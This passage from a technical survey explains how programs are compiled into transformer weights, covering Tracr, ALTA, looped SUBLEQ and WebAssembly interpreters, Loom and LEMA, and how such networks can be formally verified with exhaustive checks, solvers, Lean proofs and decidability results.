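ALTA also avoids Tracr's large tables. It represents the update function by rules that include only the relevant variables, with one hidden unit per rule. For example, 1,000 rules are enough to recognize 1,000 five-letter words, while a complete table would have $26^5$ entries, or almost 12 million. This matters most for ALTA's largest example, SCAN, a benchmark in which a system has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The ALTA program parses the command into a tree, then reads the actions off the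 tree. Its variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations, but the compiled network has fewer than 2,000 hidden units. It solves every example in the dataset, though the longest ones take up to 512 layers.

For addition, the number of layers is two more than the number of digits, and the compiled network made no errors on a sample of numbers with up to 50 digits. Shaw and colleagues also wrote an interpreter for SUBLEQ, a computer with a single instruction.

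Their software can run a program directly or compile it into a network, and the outputs can differ. If an attention head should select exactly one position but selects none or two, the result is undefined. The interpreter stops with an error message as soon as the program uses that result, while the compiled network still produces an output. The interpreter and the network agree, up to numerical approximation, only for well-formed programs. A guarantee about the weights therefore also needs a proof that no permitted input leads to an undefined value.

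Another approach uses production systems, which come from classical AI. A program in a production system is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, that the computer goes through repeatedly until a stopping condition holds. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, developed a production system language called PSL. To keep the rules simple enough for a transformer, they allowed conditions only to require that certain variables have certain values, and actions only to write values into variables. One compiler turns the PSL program into instructions for an abstract machine that works with symbolic queries, keys and values, and another turns those instructions into weight matrices.

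PSL makes it easier to write programs that manipulate patterns of symbols. In the main example, the prompt shows a question with its answer, followed by a new question of the same form. If the prompt pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)", the network should turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". It should also work with meaningless symbols, where knowledge of English can't help. Smolensky and colleagues show that PSL can express any computation. Their compiled programs run on a modified transformer that consists only of discrete attention, so the weights don't fit an ordinary language model. They leave open whether trained models solve such tasks in a similar way.

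### Compiled programs as an answer key

Researchers have mostly used compiled transformers to test interpretability tools, which are meant to identify the algorithm a network uses. These tools are hard to check on trained networks, because nobody knows the algorithm, but on a compiled network researchers can compare a tool's output with the program.

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs and their compiled weights. Some add 1 to each number or take its square root. Others sort a sequence, compute its median or check whether it is a palindrome. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP operations, and the longest uses 43. The largest network has 2.7 million parameters. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs, and people had to write the rest. RASP was hard for the models of the time. Given 20 examples and five attempts per task, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of 101 tasks (56%) in RASP,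 compared with 96% when it could use Python.

Every network had to agree with a Python function on 1,000 random inputs of up to ten elements. Many of the networks could be tested more strongly, by checking every input up to that length. With a vocabulary of five symbols, there are only about 12 million such inputs.

Even that would only show agreement with the Python function, which could share a mistake with the RASP program. Thurnherr and Scheurer print an example RASP program that is meant to mark prime numbers, but it wrongly counts 4 as prime. It checks for divisors from 2 up to, but not including, half the number, so it has none to check for 4.

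Success on compiled networks is also weak evidence that a tool will be useful on trained ones. Most compiled weights are zero and each variable has its own slots, so the algorithm is unusually easy to find. Lindner and colleagues therefore call such tests a minimum bar. They tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them with gradient descent, but compression changed the encoding in a sorting network, so the program no longer described it exactly.

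For this reason, the 86 networks in *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) are trained. 85 of them were each trained to imitate a Tracr program, and 59 of these programs come from TracrBench. The last network follows a published circuit for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The training procedure replaces an intermediate value in both the program and the network with the value from another input, and penalizes the network if the two outputs differ. It also penalizes the network if replacing a part that should be irrelevant changes the output.

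The 16 networks in the main evaluation passed all such tests on held-out data. When Gupta and colleagues instead set supposedly irrelevant parts to zero, some outputs changed. This may mean that the networks don't follow the intended algorithms exactly, although many researchers consider setting values to zero an unreliable test. The benchmark still ranked circuit-finding methods clearly, which earlier comparisons had not done. ACDC, which tests each connection by intervening on it, found the right circuits significantly more often than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts.

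Compiled programs can also serve as training data. Thurnherr and Riesen compiled about 533,000 random programs and trained a transformer to recover each program from its weights. On new examples, 73% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. But the decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled, and it was trained only on Tracr's sparse weights.

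Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, needed cases with known answers to test a measure of whether two networks use the same algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity measure averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs.

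### Rules for natural language

Unlike these tasks, natural language has no exact rules, but the essay *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* applies weights set by hand, without any training, to it. Its transformers translate English into French on a toy corpus of about 150 sentences and judge whether sentences are grammatical on a corpus of a couple hundred. A small recurrent network rates whether a text is positive or negative.

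The method gives each slot of the vector a linguistic meaning. The word "sat", for instance, is the sum of the slots for sitting, verb, past tense and "needs an agent". The weight matrices then consist of named connections between slots. In the network for positive and negative texts, "not" activates a slot for negation, which reverses the effect of "good". This network's lexicon has about 55 entries, nearly all from its 14 example sentences. The essay points out that such a network will do disproportionately well on sentences the programmer has already looked at, just as a trained network does on its training data. It also predicts that more work could drastically scale up the results.

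Hand-written rules work better when the language comes from a small grammar, as SCAN does. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) describes a RASP program for another such benchmark, in which a system translates English sentences into logical formulas. The program first looks up each word's part of speech and its verb types, of which a word can have up to four, as "liked" does. In principle, one could compile the program into transformer weights.

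Smolensky and colleagues note that decades of attempts to write down the rules of ordinary English have failed to cover how people actually use it. Weiss and colleagues likewise don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language. Without such rules, there is also no specification to check a network against. One can prove that a compiled network sorts correctly because "sorted" has an exact definition, but "a good French translation" has none, so even if somebody chose every weight of a translator by hand, its quality could only be tested.

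## General-purpose computers compiled into transformers

Tracr and similar compilers produce a new network for every program. The alternative is to compile an *interpreter*, a program that reads another program as input and runs it. The weights then stay the same for every program, and the network receives the program along with its data, as an ordinary computer does. The SUBLEQ interpreter that Shaw and colleagues wrote in ALTA works this way.

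### One instruction in a loop

SUBLEQ stands for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". An instruction names two memory cells, $a$ and $b$, and a place $c$ in the program. The computer subtracts the number in $a$ from the number in $b$ and stores the result in $b$. If the result is zero or negative, it jumps to instruction $c$. Otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. With unlimited memory, this one instruction can express any computation, but even simple things take several steps. Adding 3 to 5 requires a spare cell $z$ that starts at 0:

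| Instruction | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Subtract $x$ from $z$ | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| Subtract $z$ from $y$ | 3 | 8 | −3 |
| Subtract $z$ from $z$ | 3 | 8 | 0 |

Every jump in this program leads to the next instruction, so the jumps make no difference.

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) gives the weights of a looped transformer that runs SUBLEQ programs, executing one instruction per pass. Some input positions hold the program, others hold the memory, and a few serve as a scratchpad that includes the program counter (the address of the current instruction). Every position carries its own address in the same binary code that Wei and colleagues use.

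To read a cell, attention compares an address in the scratchpad with the addresses of all positions. The design uses the same matrix for queries and keys, so the scratchpad matches itself as well as the cell it should read. It therefore receives the average of its own old content $v_{\text{old}}$ and the content $v$ of the cell. The feed-forward layer then removes the old content:

$$2\cdot\frac{v_{\text{old}}+v}{2}-v_{\text{old}}=v$$

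The branch depends on whether the result $m$ is zero or negative. For integer $m$, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(m)+\mathrm{ReLU}(m-1)$ is 1 when $m \le 0$ and 0 otherwise. Two more ReLU units per address bit use this value to choose between the jump target and the next instruction.

One pass takes nine layers. A longer program needs more positions and slightly longer addresses, but no more layers. Giannou and colleagues also describe a richer instruction that can apply other functions, such as matrix multiplication. With it, 13 layers are enough to approximate a matrix inverse or run gradient descent on another neural network included in the input.

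The proofs omit the small error that softmax leaves, so they hold exactly only for hard attention over the real numbers. On an actual machine, any remaining error carries into the next pass, and a program may need millions of passes.

The loop matters more than attention does. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) describes a SUBLEQ computer with 23 feed-forward layers and no attention. The computer handles one bit per loop and passes the carry to the next loop.

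### A WebAssembly interpreter

Large programs are tedious to write in SUBLEQ. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), the March post on Percepta's blog, describes a transformer that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C compilers can target. The transformer has 7 layers, a width of 36 and 18 attention heads, each with queries and keys of two numbers. Going by the dimensions in the post, its layers contain 63,504 weights.

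This network generates one token at a time, like a language model. The prompt contains the program, and the network's output is an *execution trace*, a record of what each instruction did. WebAssembly keeps its intermediate results on a stack. To add 3 and 5, a program pushes both numbers onto the stack and then replaces them with their sum:

| Instruction in the prompt | What the network writes | Stack afterwards |
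|---|---|---|
| Push 3 | 3, depth +1 | 3 |
| Push 5 | 5, depth +1 | 3, 5 |
| Add | 8, depth −1 | 8 |

Each number takes four tokens, one per byte, and a fifth token records the change in depth. Two more instructions output the 8 and halt.

Like Bates's transformer, the network must compute the machine's current state from its record of earlier steps. To find the stack depth, an attention head that weights all positions equally averages the changes in depth, and the network multiplies that average by the number of changes. In the example, the average is 1/3 and there are 3 changes, so the depth is 1. Other heads compute the current instruction and the depth of function calls the same way.

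The network's memory uses the code with squares from the section on lookup. A value stored at address $j$ has the key $(2j,-j^2)$, and a query for address $i$ is $(i,1)$. For a query to address 2, addresses 0 to 4 score 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, so address 2 scores highest. The post omits the minus sign in the key, but without it the largest address would always score highest.

If a program writes to the same address twice, the two writes have identical keys. Under Tzamos's rule for ties, attention would return the average of the old and new values, so the lookup also has to favor the latest write. A designer could add a small bonus to the score that grows with the step number. The right address scores only 1 higher than its neighbors, so in a run of a million steps the bonus could grow by at most about a millionth per step.

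### Faster lookups

Ordinary attention compares each query with every earlier key, so one head makes about 500 billion comparisons over a trace of a million tokens. Tzamos avoids this by treating two-number keys as points in a plane and a query as a direction. The best match is the point farthest in that direction, which is on the *convex hull*, the outline that a rubber band around all the points would form. The decoder keeps the hull in order as it generates tokens and searches it in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the trace length. A binary search over a million points takes about 20 steps, so the whole trace needs about 20 million steps instead of 500 billion comparisons.

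*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, by @austegard.com, attributes the speedup to the shape of the scores. They rise up to the right address and fall after it, so a search can discard a large part of the remaining addresses at each step. The saving doesn't come from discarding points inside the hull, because all memory keys lie on a parabola, so every distinct address is on the hull.

Tzamos reports that the network runs at more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. At this speed, it runs a compiled Sudoku solver that got every benchmark puzzle right and solved a famously hard one in under three minutes.

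The fast decoder works for hard attention, and Tzamos leaves open whether exact softmax can be equally fast. The network in the post is a standard PyTorch transformer, which uses softmax, so a proof about it covers the fast decoder only if somebody also shows that both produce the same tokens.

### Reimplementations

The post came without code or weights, but other people soon rebuilt the design. An AI system, directed by a software architect, wrote @austegard.com's version in a day and a half. It had 12 instructions and 964 parameters, and its traces were identical to an ordinary interpreter's on every test program. The project also tried to train a transformer to execute programs. The trained network learned to fetch both numbers from the stack but not to add them reliably, and at best got 39 of 50 traces completely right. oaustegard's *llm-as-computer* describes a later version that has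 55 instructions and ran 1.2 million steps in 17 milliseconds.

*WASM Interpreter Transformer* is another reimplementation, with 19 operations, and it passed all 50 of its test programs. Its last step uses the code with squares again. If the result is $R$, token $t$ gets the score $2tR-t^2$, so the correct token gets the highest score as long as the error in $R$ is below 0.5. Its multiplication is less general, because it computes $\max(0,x)\cdot y$, which equals $xy$ only if $x$ isn't negative. The 50 tests don't rule out a program that supplies a negative $x$. The network also relies on position codes that other software computes for each program in advance, so a proof that it interprets programs correctly would have to include that software.

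Percepta has since published its code as *transformer-vm*, which can also compile a program directly into the weights, so the prompt no longer has to contain the program. According to PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*, another Percepta post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*, is about this step. An outside developer's partial port, *mlx-transformer-vm*, includes tests that compare it with the original on programs such as addition and Fibonacci numbers.

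### A machine of fixed size

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) returns to the looped transformer and keeps the whole state of the machine in one table of numbers. By default, the table has 1,024 columns of 155 numbers each. Of these, 32 serve as the scratchpad, 928 hold one instruction each, and 64 hold data. Each pass overwrites the table, so a step takes the same amount of computation at the start of a run as after a million steps. The network has 4.7 million parameters and runs programs compiled from a subset of C, including a Snake game with 210 instructions.

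| | Giannou and colleagues | Tzamos | Turkcan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1 | WebAssembly | 22 |
| Layers | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Where the program is | Input positions | Prompt | Columns of the table |
| Memory | Overwritten | Searched for in the trace | Overwritten |
| Cost per step during a run | Constant | Grows slowly | Constant |

Loom implements 22 instructions in fewer layers than Giannou and colleagues needed for one, because all 22 share a single subtraction circuit. The layers before that circuit only prepare the two numbers that go into it. For instance, a designer can copy a number by subtracting zero from it.

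The circuit computes all bits of the difference in one layer. For the bit with place value $P$, it drops all higher bits of the two numbers and takes the difference $D$ of what remains. The bit of the result is 1 exactly when $D$ lies between $-P$ and $-1$ or between $P$ and $2P-1$. In 5 − 3, the bit with place value 2 depends on the last two bits of each number, 01 and 11. Here $D=1-3=-2$, so the bit is 1, which is correct because the answer, 2, is 10 in binary.

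Six ReLU units per bit test these ranges exactly, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ is 1 for every integer $t\ge 0$ and 0 for every negative integer. Turkcan proved the circuit correct for numbers of any fixed length and also checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

The proof assumes that every input is exactly −1 or 1, but attention only approximates these values. Loom therefore ends each pass with a rounding step, much like that of Wei and colleagues, which resets any stored value within 0.1 of −1 or 1 to that number. The proof extends to a run of any length if no stored value drifts by more than 0.1 in a single pass.

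Some of Loom's instructions also work correctly only under additional conditions. FIND returns the position of a value in memory, but if the value occurs twice, attention mixes the two positions and the result is meaningless. The compiler assumes this doesn't happen and doesn't check for it.

### Transformers and ordinary computers

These designs show that transformers can simulate computers. Computers can also run transformers, but with ordinary attention the work per token grows with the length of the text. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) defines a kind of attention that lets transformers and computers simulate each other efficiently.

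In latest exact match attention (LEMA), queries and keys consist only of −1s and 1s. A query returns the value from the most recent earlier position with an identical key, or zero if there is none. This makes a null key unnecessary, and a new write to an address replaces the old one. A computer can store the keys and values in a dictionary, with one lookup and one update per head for each token.

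Brösamle compares these transformers with *word-RAMs*, idealized computers whose memory cells each hold $w$ bits and whose programs can access any cell in one step. For every word-RAM program, some LEMA transformer produces the same output whenever the program halts. The transformer generates a number of tokens proportional to $w$ for each step of the program. Conversely, a word-RAM can run any LEMA transformer with $N$ parameters in a number of steps per token proportional to $N$, however long the text is. Translating a program into a transformer and back multiplies its running time by at most the program's length times a polynomial in $w$, not counting the time for input and output.

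Both theorems assume floating-point arithmetic instead of exact real numbers, and the required precision grows only with the logarithm of $w$. Converting the transformer back to a computer efficiently requires exact matches. If the best match could be inexact, the computer would have to search all the keys for the one with the largest score, and nobody knows a comparably fast exact method for keys of many dimensions. Tzamos can search quickly because the keys in that construction have only two dimensions.

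LEMA can also be used in trained networks. Brösamle trained LEMA language models with up to 834 million parameters, and the larger ones predicted text about as well as ordinary transformers slightly more than half their size.

### A correct interpreter and a safe program

An interpreter is correct if it produces the program's output for every program and every input on which the program halts, and never reports a result for a run that doesn't halt. A proof of this covers every program, including those not yet written. Tzamos makes a claim of this kind for the Sudoku solver, saying that if the solver is correct, then so is the transformer's execution.

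Like a compiler, a transformer that runs programs correctly preserves their mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file or looping forever. For example, a SUBLEQ instruction jumps when the result of its subtraction is zero or negative. If it subtracts $z$ from $z$ and its jump target is itself, the result is always zero and the program never ends. A network that stopped would be interpreting the program incorrectly.

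The same applies when a language model writes the program, as Tzamos proposes. If a user asks for 3 + 5 and the model writes a program for 3 + 6, the interpreter will correctly return 9. People have since put processors inside pretrained models. *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026), for example, compiles one into a Qwen model. Turkcan suggests that a design like Loom could guarantee that safety rules inside a perception model execute correctly. The network would then apply the rules as written, but the rules could still be bad, or the perception model could fail to recognize the situation correctly.

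Another project that builds on Tzamos's design, *Transformer VM*, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular run followed its program. The proof is useful to someone who doesn't trust the person running the network, but it doesn't show whether the program was a good one either.

There is also no general method for checking the programs. Suppose a tool could tell, for any prompt, whether an interpreter network with unlimited memory will ever output a certain forbidden token. One could take any program that never outputs this token and add a final instruction that outputs it. The tool would then show whether the original program ever reaches its end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs, so the tool can't exist. This is true even if the interpreter's weights are simple and completely understood, because the difficulty comes from the programs.

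Actual machines have finite memory, so whether a program halts is decidable in principle. Loom's default version has 64 data cells of 8 bits and a 10-bit program counter. If a program writes only to those cells, the machine has at most $2^{522}$ states, or about $10^{157}$. A run with more steps than that must have repeated a state, so it will never halt. But no computer could go through that many states. A limit on the number of steps is more practical and ensures that every run ends, but some runs will end without an answer.

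Turing's result also allows proofs about particular programs. The addition program above has no backward jumps, so it always halts after three instructions. If the interpreter is proved correct, a proof about the program is also a proof about the network's output. The proof about the program has to use the interpreter's arithmetic, however. Loom's 8-bit numbers range from −128 to 127 and wrap around, so the addition program computes 100 + 100 as −56, which is correct in that arithmetic.

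## Ways to prove that a constructed network meets its specification

An interpreter must use the same weights for every program and every input. To keep the correctness proof manageable, designers prove small parts correct separately and then prove that the parts work together.

### Joining proved parts

Take the half adder from Bates's library. Its specification is that for any two bits $x$ and $y$, it outputs a sum bit $s$ and a carry bit $c$ with

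$$x+y=2c+s$$

There are only four pairs of bits, so working through all four proves this.

Two half adders can add three bits: $a$, $b$ and an incoming carry $r$. The first adds $a$ and $b$ and outputs $s_1$ and $c_1$. The second adds $s_1$ and $r$ and outputs $s$ and $c_2$. Since $s_1$ is a bit, the specification applies to both:

$$a+b=2c_1+s_1,\qquad s_1+r=2c_2+s$$

Adding the two equations and cancelling $s_1$ gives

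$$a+b+r=2(c_1+c_2)+s$$

The left side is at most 3, so $c_1$ and $c_2$ can't both be 1. Their sum therefore equals their OR, which the last two layers of the full adder compute. If $c$ is that OR, then $a+b+r=2c+s$, as a full adder requires.

The same reasoning covers a chain of full adders. Column $k$ has place value $2^k$ and passes its carry to column $k+1$. If we multiply each column's equation by its place value and add the equations, every carry between two columns appears once on each side and cancels. The sum of the two input numbers therefore equals the value of the sum bits plus that of the final carry. Four cases and a few lines of algebra prove that the adder is correct for binary numbers of any length.

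The proof requires that the inputs to each part be exactly 0 or 1 and that the second half adder leave $c_1$ unchanged. If attention delivers two inputs of 0.9 instead of 1, the half adder outputs a carry of 0.8 and a sum of 0.2 instead of 1 and 0, so the errors double after one block. Bates meets the second condition by copying unused slots through ReLU, which preserves 0 and 1. In a network like Loom, which stores bits as −1 and 1, the same copying would turn every −1 into 0.

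*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) builds a transformer that simulates a word-RAM and proves one proposition for each block. One block reads values from memory using attention, and the next computes the results using only a feed-forward network. The proof for the feed-forward block relies on the earlier blocks recovering the same values at every position within a step.

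### Trusting the compiler

Such a proof covers a network's design, but the weights come from software that may contain bugs. Brösamle, for example, proved the word-RAM theorem on paper but checked the released compilers only on selected examples. The theorem would hold even if a compiler produced wrong weights for a program nobody had tried.

Compilers for ordinary code have the same problem, and one solution is to verify the compiler itself by proving once that every compiled program behaves like its source program. CompCert, a compiler for C, is the best-known example. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes using coding agents in parallel to port CompCert to Lean in six weeks. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

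Another option is to check each output instead of proving the compiler correct. *A Proof-Producing Compiler for Blockchain Applications* (2023) describes a compiler that generates a proof of correctness for each program it compiles, and Lean checks the proof. Even if the compiler has bugs, a proof that a faulty program is correct would fail Lean's check. This approach would suit compilers that produce network weights, since a user could check a finished network without trusting the software that made it.

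Both approaches now take less human work. Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs of the Axon compiler in Lean, and *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes using testing and audits only for the specifications and the parts without proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how an AI agent proved the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, another verified compiler.

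Nobody seems to have published a compiler to transformer weights with a machine-checked proof. The closest work may be Cajal, a small programming language for which Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, prove a compiler correct in the ordinary mathematical way. The compiler represents "true" as the vector (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1), and turns functions into matrices. For instance, the function that always returns "true" becomes

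$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

By the theorem, a program's compiled vector equals a value's vector if and only if the program evaluates to that value. The "only if" is necessary because a useless compiler that turned everything into the same vector would satisfy the "if" half alone.

The theorem in the follow-up, *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025), covers the compiler's specification but not the roughly 200 lines of Python that implement it. A mistake in that code would make the weights wrong even though the theorem is true. *Compiling to transformers* extends Cajal to transformers and also proves its compiler correct.

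Cajal programs can take inputs from other parts of a network. The theorem covers these inputs only if they are vectors that the compiler could have produced. A trained part might instead supply (1.3, 4.7), and the function that always returns "true" would then output (6, 0), which is neither "true" nor "false". Velez-Ginorio and colleagues therefore use experiments to find out how compiled neurons behave when linked to learned ones.

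### Running every input

An exhaustive check runs the network on every input in a finite set. It requires no knowledge of the design, and because it uses the finished weights, it also catches mistakes by the compiler. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two Tracr networks that detect the letters "ab" in different ways. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 strings of a's and b's with one to four letters. This proves that the networks compute the same function on those strings, but not that they agree on longer ones.

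For addition, allowing each number one more digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100. The table compares the speed of the 8-bit check by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, about 73,000 inputs per second, with a generous assumption of a thousand machines that each check a billion pairs per second.

| Digits per number | Pairs | At 73,000 per second | At a trillion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 5 months | 1 second |
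| 9 | $10^{18}$ | 430,000 years | 12 days |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | 43 million years | 3 years |
| 20 | $10^{40}$ | $4\times10^{27}$ years | $3\times10^{20}$ years |

A single patient user could therefore check all pairs of six-digit numbers. Ten digits is about the limit for anyone, and no conceivable computer could check all pairs of 20-digit numbers.

A designer can still prove a 20-digit adder correct by combining both methods. If the network handles one decimal column at a time, each column takes two digits and a carry, so it has only $10\times10\times2=200$ possible inputs. Checking all 200 proves that the column is correct, and the argument about cancelling carries, with 10 in place of 2, then proves that the whole adder is correct. The proof requires showing that the network consists of such columns, which is much easier for a constructed network than for a trained one.

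### Solvers and bound propagation

Other tools try to cover all inputs without running the network on each one. They take the finished network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition the output should meet. They either prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, return an input for which it fails, or stop without an answer.

*Interval bound propagation*, the simplest method, computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. Suppose we want to use it to show that the XOR circuit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ never outputs more than 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs at most 1, and the method gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two units are never positive at the same time, which the method doesn't take into account.

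Methods of the CROWN family keep track of such connections by bounding each unit with a straight line. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$. The output is therefore at most

$$\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1$$

Here the inputs cancel and the bound is exact. In larger networks the lines usually give a somewhat loose bound, so the method may fail to prove a true condition.

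A complete solver avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. Every ReLU unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, and once the solver has fixed which of the two each unit does, the network is linear and easy to analyze. With $k$ undecided units, there are up to $2^k$ cases. Katz and colleagues, who built the solver Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method takes exponential time on some networks.

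Constructed networks can also be hard to verify. Bates's gates can turn any logical formula into a network of roughly the same size, with small integer weights. Deciding whether some combination of input bits makes this network output 1 is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved NP-complete.

Most constructed networks should still be far easier to verify than this worst case. In each layer of Bates's half adder, only two units compute anything, and the others copy numbers that are never negative. A solver can fix those copying units immediately, so they add no cases. Most weights are zero, which keeps the equations short. If all values are bits, a tool can also translate the whole network into a logical formula and use a SAT solver. This avoids irrelevant counterexamples like the inputs 0.5 and 0, for which the XOR circuit outputs 0.5. A good way to measure the time saved would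 be to run the same solver on a compiled and a trained network for the same task.

### Transformers are harder

Transformers are harder to verify because they can take inputs of different lengths. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a given transformer accepts any input. Many verification problems can be stated as this question. For example, one can verify an adder by extending it into a network that accepts exactly those inputs on which the adder is wrong. The adder is correct if the extended network accepts no input.

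They prove that no algorithm can answer this for all transformers with hard attention and sufficiently expressive position codes, even if each input is read in a single pass. It doesn't help to let the number of bits per value grow only with the logarithm of the input length. The problem becomes solvable in principle with a fixed number format or a limit on input length:

| Transformers | Does it accept any input? |
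|---|---|
| Hard attention, inputs of any length | Undecidable |
| Fixed number format, inputs of any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Limit on input length | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |

NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP, so checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. The complexity in the last row depends on how one measures the size of the problem. A limit of a million tokens takes only seven digits to write, but it allows inputs a million tokens long. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete if its size is measured by the number of digits in the limit, and NP-complete if it is measured by the input length the limit allows.

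Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, show one source of the difficulty. They describe a small program for hard-attention transformers that accepts a string only if it contains a complete binary count, from 0000 to 1111 in the four-bit example, with a letter and a # after each number. The program uses attention to check that each number is one larger than the previous one. With 20 bits instead of four, the shortest accepted string has about 23 million characters. Someone who tested the network only on shorter strings would see it reject them all, and might wrongly conclude that it rejects every string.

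Bergsträßer and colleagues stack such counts to construct networks whose shortest accepted string has a length doubly exponential in the size of the network. They prove that deciding whether a hard-attention transformer accepts any string, or whether two of them accept the same strings, is EXPSPACE-complete. Either problem can therefore require exponential memory and, under standard assumptions, doubly exponential time. Both problems remain this hard if every layer attends only to earlier positions and copies from the latest best match, but copying from the earliest best match makes them somewhat easier.

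These hard cases are themselves constructed networks. They need only fixed-precision integers, so integer weights alone don't make transformers easy to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues propose looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters. A network compiled for one narrow task might belong to such a class, but an interpreter that can run any program probably wouldn't.

### Verifying the source program

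Someone who has a program and trusts the compiler can verify the program instead of the weights. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this for C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. Its bracket checker, like the two-layer one by Yang and colleagues, compares the counts of opening and closing brackets at every position.

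One way to compare two programs that use counts is to translate them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, in which each count becomes a number that changes as symbols arrive. The model checker Kind2 then tries to prove that the programs accept the same strings, for strings of any length. If they don't, Kind2 can return a string that only one of them accepts.

Jiang and colleagues used this to search for simpler versions of 18 programs. A search algorithm proposed candidates, Kind2 compared them with the original, and each counterexample guided the next attempt. The procedure found an equivalent program within five minutes in 15 cases, and Kind2 ran for between 10 and 91 seconds of that time.

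A run without Kind2, in which the search learned from examples alone, shows why the proof is useful. For one language, the search found a program that classified all 200 held-out strings correctly but misclassified 2 of the 800 training strings.

Whether a C-RASP program accepts any string at all is also undecidable, so Kind2 can't succeed every time. Its proofs use exact whole numbers. They apply to a compiled network only if the compiler is correct and the network's arithmetic is precise enough to distinguish neighboring counts.

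### TorchLean

A network often exists as code that runs, as a file exported for a solver, and as formulas in a proof. Each conversion between these forms can change the function without raising an error. For example, an exporter might handle the attention mask differently, so that a position can attend to later tokens. The solver's proof would then apply to a different network from the one that runs.

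*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings a network's definition, execution and verification into Lean. The user defines the network in a PyTorch-like style, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of basic operations. It can interpret this graph with exact real numbers for proofs, with a bit-level model of float32 for execution, or with intervals for bounds. Theorems, runs and bounds therefore all refer to the same graph.

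External solvers can still do the difficult search. They output a certificate, containing for example bounds for every unit, and a checker in Lean recomputes the steps against the graph. A bug in the solver can cause the certificate to be rejected, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

George and colleagues tested this on small networks. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the checker proved for 318 of 360 test images that changing every input value by up to 0.02 can't change the classification. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. On 30 harder problems from VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, interval bounds proved none and TorchLean's own CROWN methods proved 6. An external solver reached 13, but its results count as proved only once Lean has replayed them. These are trained networks, so the results don't show whether networks with compiled weights would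 be easier to verify.

Exact semantics can be very slow. One stage of a test with a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit model of float32, about 80,000 times as long.

Lean can also run networks with the processor's own floating-point numbers, but its proof checker can't be used to reason about those. George and colleagues used this faster arithmetic to replay the bounds in the VNN-COMP test, so those results depend on an implementation that hasn't been verified in Lean. The proofs also don't cover code for graphics processors or the programs that import networks. According to TorchLean's package page, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the checks on a captured PyTorch or JAX model apply to the imported graph and don't prove that it matches the original Python program.

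In this framework, the designer of a constructed adder could write the proof about cancelling carries as a Lean theorem about the graph, then run the same graph in the float32 model, where sums of a few bits are exact. The theorem would apply on a graphics processor only if the processor's code computed the same function as the graph. George and colleagues treat this equivalence as an assumption that users have to state and test.

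## From exact proofs to the arithmetic that runs

A proof over the real numbers leaves out rounding, and constructed networks can be especially sensitive to it because their designers often rely on large numbers cancelling exactly.

### Whole numbers in bfloat16

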